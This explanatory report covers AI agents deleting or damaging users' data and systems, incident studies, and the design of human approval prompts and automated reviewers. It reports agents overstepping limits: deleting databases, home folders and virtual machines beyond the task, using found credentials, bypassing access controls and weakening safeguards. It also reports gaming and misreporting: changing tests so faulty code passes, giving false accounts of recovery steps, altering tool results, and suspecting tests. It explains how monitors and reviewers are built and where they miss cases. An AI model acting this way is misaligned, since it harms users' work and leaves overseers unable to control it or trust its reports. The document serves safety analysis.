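TV4 then investigated and denied the story. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 found human error caused the deletion, a backup had failed and no AI was involved. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, gives the same explanation. The raw footage survives, so the editors can cut the series again for a launch in 2027. Tom's Hardware still attributes the deletion to an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but includes TV4's denial in the article. TV4's finding is not independent, but the only evidence against it comes from anonymous sources, so the case should not count as a deletion by an agent unless better evidence appears.

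### Why small firms are exposed

In all four database cases, the agent could reach live data from its development environment. Larger companies tend to keep development and live systems in separate accounts with separate passwords. Grigorev saw no point in that as the only developer, and he added the second website to the existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He kept a single AWS account after the deletion. He considers separate accounts better practice, but thinks they require more administration than one person should take on.

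*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers held credentials for the live database, and two of their agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table, on the live system. Both were temporary tables that the developer had made shortly before and meant to rebuild, so nothing was lost, but the setup would not have stopped the same command from deleting a table of customers. The example is anonymous and doesn't show how common such setups are.

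Owners may also not know how much access they have granted. Crane thought he had stored a token for domains. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) found that users similarly misunderstood coding agents' own permissions. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In 17 of them, a control existed but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the user noticed only after damage had occurred. Yan picked well-documented episodes that involved a failure of control, so these figures do not show how often controls fail.

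PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had backups, but deleting the database also put the backups out of the owner's reach. The provider's hidden copy saved both firms, but other owners can't count on that. After the PocketOS recovery, a children's science-education business asked Railway for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Its post does not blame an agent. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, while this business had deleted data inside a database that was still running. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't cover deletions inside a running database either, and the command that emptied Lemos's tables was of that kind.

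A backup stored elsewhere can still contain the damage. In one of Yan's episodes, an agent corrupted a file, and the bad version reached both version control and the backups before anyone noticed. Grigorev now exports a backup every night to storage that neither Terraform nor deleting the database can affect, and he keeps older versions. A script also restores the latest automatic backup each day and runs a query on it to check that it works.

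### Settings, packages and permissions

Agents have also damaged the computers they work on without deleting anyone's documents. In the best-known example, from 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to connect from his laptop to his desktop computer but did not know its network address. He asked an agent to find the desktop and log in, then walked away and forgot about it.

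In an account quoted by Neowin, Shlegeris says he found ten minutes later that the agent had logged in to the desktop, looked around and begun upgrading its software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When the upgrade seemed slow, the agent investigated why. When the upgrade finished but the new kernel wasn't in use, the agent edited the settings of GRUB, the program that loads the kernel at startup. Shlegeris was "amused enough to just let it continue", and the desktop no longer started.

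Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reports that the laptop had a stored key that opened the desktop without a password, and that Shlegeris's account there had administrator rights, so nothing blocked the agent. The agent had done what was asked once it logged in. Each later step was routine maintenance, which may be why it looked harmless even to Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who came back while he could still have stopped the agent.

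Most cases from 2025 and 2026 are less dramatic. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how far the harm reached, 15% involved system files. In one report, the agent Cline corrupted its own settings file while installing a connector to another program, then deleted the file and the access tokens in it. Gemini CLI, running in a full-access mode, tried to fix a problem with one missing file by deleting all of Apple's command-line developer tools. The study's text describes the tools as removed, but its list of reports mentions only an attempt.

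In another report, a Cursor agent changed `.zshrc`, a file of commands that a Mac runs whenever the user opens a shell. The user had meant to let only read-only commands run without approval, and had included `echo` because it normally prints text on the screen. But when `echo` is followed by `>>` and a file name, it adds the text to that file instead. An agent can therefore use an allowed command to change which commands run at the start of every later shell session.

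Wrong settings can also affect a business's customers. According to the same collection, Claude miscalculated the encoded form of some Cyrillic web addresses and wrote the results into a live system's configuration. One of the wrong addresses belonged to a third party. The configuration was still there, so a check for missing files would not have caught the errors.

Some of the damage comes from the harness or its installer, and approval prompts for the agent's commands do not cover it. In 2025, Claude Code's automatic updater contained commands that changed permissions on protected system folders if the user had installed Claude Code with administrator rights. Techzine reports that some machines crashed and users had to repair the permissions from a separate rescue system. Anthropic removed the commands. Anthropic's *Common installation issues* has recovery advice for people who have run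 a command such as `sudo chown -R` on `/usr`, which makes the ordinary user the owner of the system's programs. On Linux, that can disable `sudo`, the command people normally use to make administrator-level repairs.

Sandboxes can themselves cause permission problems. In the forum post *Antigravity breaks Discord and system permissions*, one user attributed crashes in Discord and similar programs to an access rule that Google's Antigravity had added to the Windows folder where many applications are installed. Zhong and colleagues list a related complaint that Codex's Windows sandbox added "deny" rules to project folders, which stopped programs from saving files there until the user removed the rules by hand.

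## How often it happens and what goes wrong

Single incidents show how a deletion can happen, but they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong, because a wiped drive is more likely to make the news than a garbled file. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, in what they call the first systematic study of the problem. In those reports, agents overwrote files more often than they deleted them, and more than half of the harm stayed inside the project folder.

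### What the 290 reports contain

The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026, so they predate GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Code's switch to auto mode. 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software faults to developers. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums and 18 from blogs. The remaining 11 are entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

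They then sorted the 290 reports by how much each one establishes: 158 are incidents, in which harm definitely occurred; 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack; and 83 are weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated effect. The figures on harm use only the 207 incidents and exploits, while the figures on causes use all 290 reports.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, which let them compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the rest of its labels and refined the definitions as they went. Many reports omit details such as whether the user got the files back, so each percentage below excludes reports where the relevant detail is unknown.

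Overwriting accounts for 44% of the harm, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, for 17%. In the overwriting cases, agents replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files and replaced real data with generated data. Safeguards that focus on deletion are poorly suited to preventing this, because changing files is an agent's normal work and several harnesses let it edit the project without asking.

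In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Users permanently lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it in another 17%, typically work they had not yet saved to version control. The damage took substantial effort to repair in 29% of cases and was easy to undo in 31%.

The agents seldom reported the damage they had caused. In 68% of the cases where the report describes the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. In 21% of cases the agent recognised the harm and apologised, as Baude's did. In the other 11% it gave a false account, for example by making up test results or recovery steps.

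Users did better, at least after the harm had occurred. Among those whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed. The study includes the unnoticed cases only because security researchers reported them, and most involved silent theft of credentials. The true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, since people don't post about losses they haven't discovered.

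### The model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues traced each report to failures by the model, the harness or the user who was supposed to review the agent's actions. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Where the failure lay | Kind of failure | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Took the wrong action | 130 | The user asked the agent to rename files, and it deleted them |
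| | Did not follow an instruction | 56 | The agent admitted that it skipped checking the user's rules while solving a problem |
| | Followed an attacker's instruction | 21 | Text in a web page led the agent to leak secrets |
| Harness (218) | A guardrail failed | 147 | The agent deleted project files that the sandbox allowed it to change |
| | The rules did not fit the task | 130 | A user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project |
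| User's review (105) | Actions ran without prompts | 80 | The user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session |
| | The prompt was uninformative | 31 | The prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains |

The three totals add up to 491, more than the 290 reports, because one report can have several causes. For example, if a user has turned prompts off, the model misjudges which files are duplicates, and the sandbox lets it write anywhere in the project, the report counts once each for the user, the model and the harness. At least 96 reports must involve both the model and the harness, because those two totals, 168 and 218, add up to 96 more than 290. The smaller categories overlap in the same way.

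The totals don't establish that harnesses cause more damage than models do. They cover all 290 reports, including the 83 weaknesses that have not yet harmed anyone, which are likely to be in the harness. GitHub issues are also meant for reporting product faults, so a user who thinks the model made a bad decision has less reason to open one.

The model's most common wrong action was pursuing a different goal from the user's, which occurred in 76 reports. For example, some agents changed a test so that faulty code would pass it. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Only 27 reports involve misuse of a tool. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the home folder, because the shell reads an unquoted `~` as the home folder's location. Similar path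 errors caused many of the best-known deletions, so these errors may be less typical than their publicity suggests.

In 38 reports, the model did not follow the user's instruction even though it was still in its context. In 28, the model did not follow the instruction because compaction had removed it, as happened to Summer Yue.

Of the reports about the harness, 52 involve filters that check the text of a command. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such filters are unreliable because a command's text is a poor guide to its effect. A longer list of forbidden commands would catch more of the harmful ones, but the filters would still be unreliable.

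The 80 reports of actions running without prompts support asking a person to approve system changes, but less strongly than they first seem to. Prompts in those sessions might have been no clearer than the ones in the 31 reports where users could not tell what they were approving.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

Public reports can't establish how often agents cause damage. That rate is the number of sessions that went wrong divided by the number of all sessions, but the reports don't give the total and include only an unknown share of the sessions that went wrong. Dividing 158 incidents by the millions of people who use these agents would therefore give a reassuringly small but meaningless figure.

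The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Someone who restores a file with one Git command has little reason to write about it, so the 40% figure for permanent loss is probably too high for everyday use. The reports can't be used to rank the products either. Claude Code appears in 97 of them, Codex in 61, Cursor in 37, Gemini in 32, Copilot in 28, and eight other harnesses in the remaining 35, but Claude Code may have had more users over the period, or users more inclined to file GitHub issues.

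The companies that run the models are in a better position to count these incidents. But when OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described the home-folder deletions in July, he said they happened "extremely rarely" and gave no rate. Even complete logs would leave some cases unclear, because often only a user's complaint shows that a deleted folder mattered.

### Harmless requests in experiments

Experiments solve the counting problem, since the researchers know how many tasks they ran. The difficulty is that they also choose the tasks.

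Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. They asked each agent to do an ordinary task, such as cleaning up temporary files or checking the code for errors, but the command also deleted source files or reset the settings. They did not tell the agents to look out for trouble. Claude Code and Copilot each ran the harmful command in 10 of the 11 tasks. Gemini CLI ran it in nine and failed to run anything in the other two. Codex's sandbox interfered with the command each time, and Codex asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The researchers did not count that as a success, because the request showed the command but not the damage it would do.

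In three of the tasks, reading one short script was enough to see the damage it would do. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI ran all three scripts anyway. This suggests the agents often didn't check what a command would do even when checking was easy, although a person asked to run a colleague's clean-up script might not read it first either. The test used models from early 2026 or before, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It measures how agents handle a harmful script but doesn't measure how often users have one.

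In the second experiment, any harm had to come from the agent's own errors. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. They started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of computer chores. For each task, a language model generated a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and slightly reworded the request to make that harm more likely, without asking for it. This produced 361 reworded requests.

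An agent then carried out each request. If it did no harm, a model reworded the request again based on what had happened, up to ten times. Other models rejected any wording that was unrealistic or that openly called for the harm. For example, an agent that was asked to set up a restricted account for remote log-in turned on password log-in for every account on the machine, which made the whole system easier to break into.

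The table shows how many of the reworded requests eventually led to harm, according to an automatic judge.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

Most of this harm was moderate or minor. The judge rated it high or critical for about 10% of requests with Haiku and about 15% with Opus, which the researchers tested on a smaller sample of 120 requests. Three researchers checked a selection of the results and confirmed 79.5% of the cases the judge had marked as harmful and 98% of those it had marked as harmless, so the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high.

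These rates are certainly much higher than a user would see in a normal week, because the method kept rewording each request until something went wrong. Between 69% and 86% of the successful attempts needed more than one rewording. A preliminary step gives a better clue to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues ran every original task five times and discarded those that caused harm even once. The counts of remaining tasks imply that they discarded eight of the 66 for Haiku and ten for Operator. Harmless requests therefore sometimes led to harm even without rewording, although the harm was judged automatically and the tasks were hand-picked.

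The harmful wordings also worked on agents other than the ones that had produced them. The researchers gave 117 confirmed examples to seven other agents, and between 35% and 54% of the requests led to harm at least once in three attempts. Vague requests to clean something up repeatedly triggered harm, and many of the deletions on home computers began with such a request. The experiment counted only overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had asked for or authorised, and only where the agent had pursued the harmful step on purpose. It excluded simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", and would probably not have counted a deletion caused by a wrong value of `$HOME`.

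### Severe overreach in OpenAI's own tasks

The closest thing to a rate comes from OpenAI's tests of new models on its employees' past work. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 9 July, explains the method. OpenAI takes a recorded task, keeps the conversation up to the last step, and has the new model produce its own version of that step. Another model simulates the computer's responses, so nothing real gets deleted. An automatic monitor then rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

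Severity level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data from cloud storage without asking. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase in its employees' real use of the model, which makes the simulation more credible. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and suspected that the model's greater persistence was partly responsible for the increase.

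In one case from that internal use, an employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol couldn't find them under the names it had, so it picked three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long tasks. Matt Shumer lost most of his home folder the day after the card came out.

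OpenAI tested separately for data loss by planting a user's own changes among the files an agent was working on and checking whether the agent overwrote them. Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for leaving them alone, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family scored 0.81 and 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. OpenAI had previously given its models extra cautionary instructions for this test and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, which may account for some of the drop from GPT-5.5's 0.88.

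The next generation was flagged less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above when Astra worked through 54,218 internal tasks, or about one in 1,600 tasks. The earlier Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks, or about one in 740. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol received 42 in 50,319 tasks, or about one in 1,200. A programmer who gave Astra 20 such tasks every working day would get about one flag every four months, so even this low rate would matter to someone who used an agent all day.

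These numbers don't measure how often agents delete data. OpenAI's four published examples for Astra involve using a password without permission, weakening a safeguard, bypassing access controls and giving another agent too many permissions. Flags for searching out credentials became more frequent with Astra, although flags overall became less frequent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a credential in an unrelated file.

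Each simulation also covers only the last step of a task, so the chance of trouble over a long session with many steps could be higher. The monitor may miss some cases because it judges a model largely by its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. The improvement remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion.

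OpenAI cautions that results from its staff's work don't directly measure safety elsewhere. Its employees work on large software projects, mostly with colleagues and backups to fall back on, and few of their tasks resemble sorting a photographer's pictures. The figures are also quickly going out of date, since OpenAI released newer models on 17 November, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

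OpenAI also tested office work in simulated email, messaging, browsing and sales programs. It deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task could be finished safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI then repeated the tests with its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval. Users' agents receive this policy by default. With it, the rate of destructive actions was 0.0% for Astra and for all three GPT-5.6 models. Other unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and messages, became less common, but Sol still produced one in 8% of the tests. The policy is only an instruction to the model, and the harness does not enforce it.

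## The case for requiring a person's approval

Jer Crane says his firm, PocketOS, lost its database even though it was running "the best model the industry sells" and had given it explicit safety rules. In his post, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, he complains that companies connect agents to live systems faster than they build protection around them, and that Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. No person had a chance to refuse the deletion between the agent's decision and the loss.

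On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a consultation on its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for its own models. The code's overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). A model must stay strictly within the bounds its operator requested, and may not expand its goals by itself or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Sub-agents must keep to limits at least as strict. A model that followed these rules would not have deleted PocketOS's volume, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. Microsoft plans to use a revised version from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well its models will follow it.

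On 10 October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an article on X about how companies should contain the models they use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that he wants an "emergency brake" to let someone with authority halt a model partway through a task. Nadella compares a model to a powerful insider, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence without being malicious, so he wants controls outside the model to limit what it can reach and do.

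Nadella's seven principles do not include approval of individual actions. Being able to stop an agent is a weaker protection than requiring it to ask first, because a person can stop it only if they are watching and have time to act. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Summer Yue was watching her agent delete her email, and for three minutes her messages did not stop it. When an action is as fast as the PocketOS deletion, a person can intervene in time only if the command is held before it runs, as it is with an approval prompt.

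Anthropic argues for replacing most approval prompts with an automated reviewer, but in the same article it concedes that the reviewer does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A few seconds against years of work

The simplest argument for approval is that refusing a harmless command does much less damage than allowing a harmful one. After a mistaken refusal, the person loses a little time while the agent explains the command or tries another way, but a harmful command may delete the only copy of a thesis. It therefore makes sense to ask the person even when the agent is probably right.

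This holds for a single prompt, but the time spent grows with the number of prompts. Two hundred prompts at five seconds each take about 17 minutes, and that time is wasted if the person still approves the one harmful command. Requiring approval helps most in households and small firms that have no backup, because they can recover the least afterwards.

A pause can also last far longer than a few seconds. William Baude's agent would have had to wait until he finished lunch, and an agent working overnight could have to wait until morning. Supporters of approval can reply that tidying up is rarely urgent. An agent could finish the page numbers first, leave every deletion to the end, and ask for approval of them all at once. That would work for many household tasks, but not when the agent has to remove something before it can continue.

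### What only the owner knows

Baude knew he was teaching from that syllabus this term. An agent can read a file's name, date and contents, but these often don't show whether the file matters or whether another copy exists. Owners also know what they meant by a vague request such as "clean this up". Microsoft's draft tells models to stay within the bounds of a request, but a request that vague sets few bounds, and the obvious way to find out what it covers is to ask the owner.

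Some of Anthropic's figures fit this argument. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so an owner can compare it with what they wanted, while a permission request often shows only a command. But users may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and Anthropic does not break the rejections down by reason, so the difference doesn't prove that people are good at spotting danger in plans.

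The argument's weakness is that an owner can know which files matter without knowing what a command will do to them. Alexey Grigorev knew how much his students' homework mattered, but he didn't know that `terraform destroy` would now delete it. Predicting a command's effect is even harder for an owner who can't read shell commands. The owner's knowledge helps only when the approval prompt names things the owner recognises, such as the client accounts folder.

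Owners can also specify in advance some of the files they want protected. A rule that blocks all changes to the photographs folder protects it without an approval prompt, if the harness can enforce the rule on shell commands as well as on its own file tools. But few people could list everything they care about before asking for a small chore, and an approval prompt might save the files they forget.

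### An agent that misreads the disk

An agent that is wrong about what is on the disk will use the same wrong belief to judge its own command. Claude Opus 5 reportedly deleted a user's profile because it mistook the folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place. If it had paused to reconsider, it would probably have judged the deletion safe, since removing a misplaced copy does no harm. Telling an agent to double-check therefore helps only if the check brings in new information, such as a list of the folder's contents.

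The PocketOS agent sent a deletion request during a task that called for no deletion, which is enough to show that it misjudged its own action. Its admission, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it", adds only weak support because, as Live Science cautions, agents can tell users what they want to hear.

A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still fail to detect the ones it did make. Crane also says he was already paying for the best model available.

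Nadella similarly concludes, in general terms, that no model should check its own work. This supports an independent check, but a second model could also provide it. And a person isn't automatically independent. If the agent mistakes a folder for a misplaced backup and asks "May I delete the misplaced backup?", the owner hears the mistaken description and will probably agree. The person has an advantage only when the harness supplies facts the agent did not choose, such as the folder's full location and the number of files in it.

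### Consent on the record

Grigorev says that when his agent suggested destroying everything at once, he thought it made sense and didn't stop it. Whether that counts as permission is debatable. Supporters of requiring explicit approval think a person's consent to a destructive act should be unambiguous.

Hua and colleagues designed an insurance scheme that pays users when an agent breaks a promise, such as never to take a destructive action without permission. The scheme therefore needs a precise definition of permission. An approval counts only if it came before the action and covers that exact session, action, tool and set of inputs. If the user approves an email to Alice, that approval does not allow the agent to change the message, send it to someone else or send another one. The harness records each approval and who or what gave it, and the scheme assumes that the agent cannot fabricate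 this record.

Supporters of required approval argue that an agent's own account of what it did isn't sufficient evidence. They cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned. Those agents were taking part in an attack, so the figure doesn't indicate how often an agent tidying a laptop would do the same. But since agents can alter these results, the record of their actions should come from a part of the system they can't edit.

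Many agents keep no such record and leave the user's permission somewhere in the conversation. Hua and colleagues tested a system for detecting rule violations on three standard sets of agent tasks. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule. After they changed the agents to produce explicit records, it detected one in 79.8%, while false alarms rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. The records covered other security-relevant facts as well as approvals, so recorded consent accounts for only part of the improvement. The experiment measured how well a verifier can establish a violation afterwards, not whether records prevent violations.

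Even a perfect record of consent doesn't show that the person who clicked "approve" read the request. It could also help a company argue that the owner accepted the risk. Matching the approval to the exact command would not have saved Grigorev's database, because the text of `terraform destroy` is the same whichever resources it would delete.

### Why "ask me first" is not a safeguard

Crane's safety rules, which he described as "in our project configuration", were text for the model to read, not settings for the harness to enforce. At each step, a model produces either a message to the user or an action for the harness to carry out. The instruction "ask me before you delete anything" makes a message more likely. But if the model proposes the deletion anyway, the harness receives an ordinary command and has no rule that makes it wait. With an enforced approval prompt, the harness holds the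 command even if the model loses track of the instruction or misinterprets it.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that has both written instructions and a separate approval system. The instructions cover matters such as security and reading a file before editing it. The approval system has manual, semi-automatic and automatic levels, and its prompts in the terminal block the agent until the user answers. Another layer limits which tools the model has. In planning mode, the model has only tools that read, so it has none for changing a file. Bui treats these layers as independent, so if the written instructions fail, the others remain in place.

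Bui also found that instructions lose their influence over a long session, and calls this "instruction fade-out". OpenDev counters it by inserting a reminder when the model has to make the relevant decision. A reminder should work better than an instruction given three hours earlier, but it is still only text, and the model can act against it.

People have relied on such text to protect things they cared about. Yue told an agent "don't action until I tell you to", and Jason Lemkin told another to observe a "code and action freeze", but both agents acted anyway.

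Written instructions are still worth having. OpenAI's confirmation policy eliminated GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive actions in the simulated office tests. Microsoft's code of conduct would similarly change what a model tends to do, through training. Either approach can reduce the number of dangerous commands that reach the harness, but neither can stop a command once it gets there. Nadella's controls outside the model are meant to do that.

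Even when an agent asks for approval in the chat, it may do more than the user approved. For example, the user may agree to "I'll remove the temporary files", and the command that follows may remove other files too. A prompt from the harness instead shows the user the command itself.

An enforced prompt can fail too. The agent that wiped Tassos M's D: drive used a flag that turned off Windows' own confirmation, so the agent must not be able to switch off the safeguard. If the harness keeps its rules in a file the agent can edit, for example, the agent could remove the rule that makes it ask. The harness also has to recognise actions that need approval, and filters that match a command's text often miss them.

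### Asking rarely or asking every time

An approval requirement can be broad or narrow. In the broad version, the agent asks before every change, including each file edit. Claude Code's old default came close to this, as did the "untrusted" policy that OpenAI has since retired from Codex. In the narrow version, the agent asks only before irreversible actions or system-level changes, such as deleting files that have no backup, reformatting a disk or editing start-up settings.

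Most defenders want to require approval only for high-stakes or destructive changes. Anthropic's advice concerns high-stakes changes to production systems, the promise that Hua and colleagues use as an example concerns destructive actions, and Crane was complaining about a deletion. None of them asks for a person to approve minor edits, such as spelling corrections.

The main objection to requiring approval is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since approving 97 of 100 requests is correct if those 97 are harmless, and Anthropic agrees that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But so many users have also turned prompts off or written very broad allow rules that habit is a believable explanation.

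Defenders reply that this counts against the broad version. People who answer a hundred prompts about harmless commands learn to assume the next one is harmless too. If a prompt appeared only twice a month, and only before something permanent, they would learn to associate prompts with danger. This is plausible, but making prompts rare may not be enough, since even early in their sessions the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands.

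The narrow version also requires someone to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and that person will miss some, such as an overwrite that looks like an ordinary edit or the test run that emptied Bruno Lemos's live database. Under the broad version, a person would have been asked to approve both kinds of action, but would probably have said yes. Much of the protection the narrow version gives up was therefore never very effective.

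A Claude Code user can set up part of the narrow version today. In auto mode, permission rules apply before the automated reviewer, so a rule that requires a prompt for `terraform destroy` sends the decision to a person. But the user has to know that the command exists and write the rule before the agent proposes running it. Many owners of home computers and small businesses could do neither, so they would need the narrow version to be the default.

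## The case for letting a second AI model decide

Anthropic and OpenAI both think a model should answer most approval prompts in the user's place. Their first reason is that people tire of the prompts, most of which concern safe commands, and then approve them without reading or switch them off. Claude Code users were approving 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, when Anthropic described its automated reviewer, and 97% by August. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without restrictions.

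If people do use prompts that way, a reviewer model only has to do better than the approvals they actually give, which is easier than matching a careful reader. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company aims to make everyday low-risk actions frictionless and to stop higher-risk ones for review.

Trębacz and colleagues also explain why the agent shouldn't review its own actions. Developers train an agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle to get around. A separate reviewer has no task to finish and only decides whether an action should run.

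### Auto mode, step by step

Suppose the shop owner's agent proposes `rm -r .cache` in Claude Code's auto mode. The harness first applies the user's rules, except for very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command. Auto mode ignores those because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

If no rule applies, the harness checks the kind of action. Reading files, searching them and editing inside the project folder need no review, except for edits to a list of protected locations. The cache deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default reviewer model.

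The reviewer starts with a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and has instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If the filter allows the command, the command runs. If the filter flags it, the model processes the same text again, reasoning before it answers, and its second decision is final. The cache deletion should pass, because the owner asked for it and it affects only files inside the project.

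The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer with a line like "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes the output of the agent's commands, where an attacker could have planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. But without them, the reviewer often can't check facts. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since made an exception for commands that could discard uncommitted work. Claude Code runs `git status` before such a command and shows the reviewer what would be lost, which helps only in folders with version control.

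The default block list covers several of the accidents described earlier. It includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, running `terraform destroy`, and deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. It also includes running `rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR"` when nothing in the conversation has given the variable a value, though the agent can try again with the folder's actual path. This last rule would not help if the agent had set the variable in an earlier command and the shell had since lost the value, which may be what happened with `$HOME` in Codex. A separate fixed rule handles deletions of the home folder, if Claude Code detects them.

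A user can lift some blocks in the chat, but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared project. "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user hasn't named the branch. By that standard, Alexey Grigorev's failure to object to `terraform destroy` would not have counted as permission.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer route. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled job, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps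 working.

### Auto-review in Codex

In Codex, the sandbox mostly determines which actions need review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, so the agent could normally delete the cache or anything else inside the workspace without review.

This reviewer reads more than Anthropic's. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the agent's actions and their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also inspect files before deciding, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It therefore has a better chance of noticing when the agent has misidentified a folder, but it also sees more of the agent's own account of the task.

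When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user. Its instructions forbid using a workaround to reach the same result. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of the seven refused cases, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

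### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless action, and a false negative when it lets a dangerous one through. A stricter reviewer usually lets through fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases of overreach from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Auto mode missed 17% of these.

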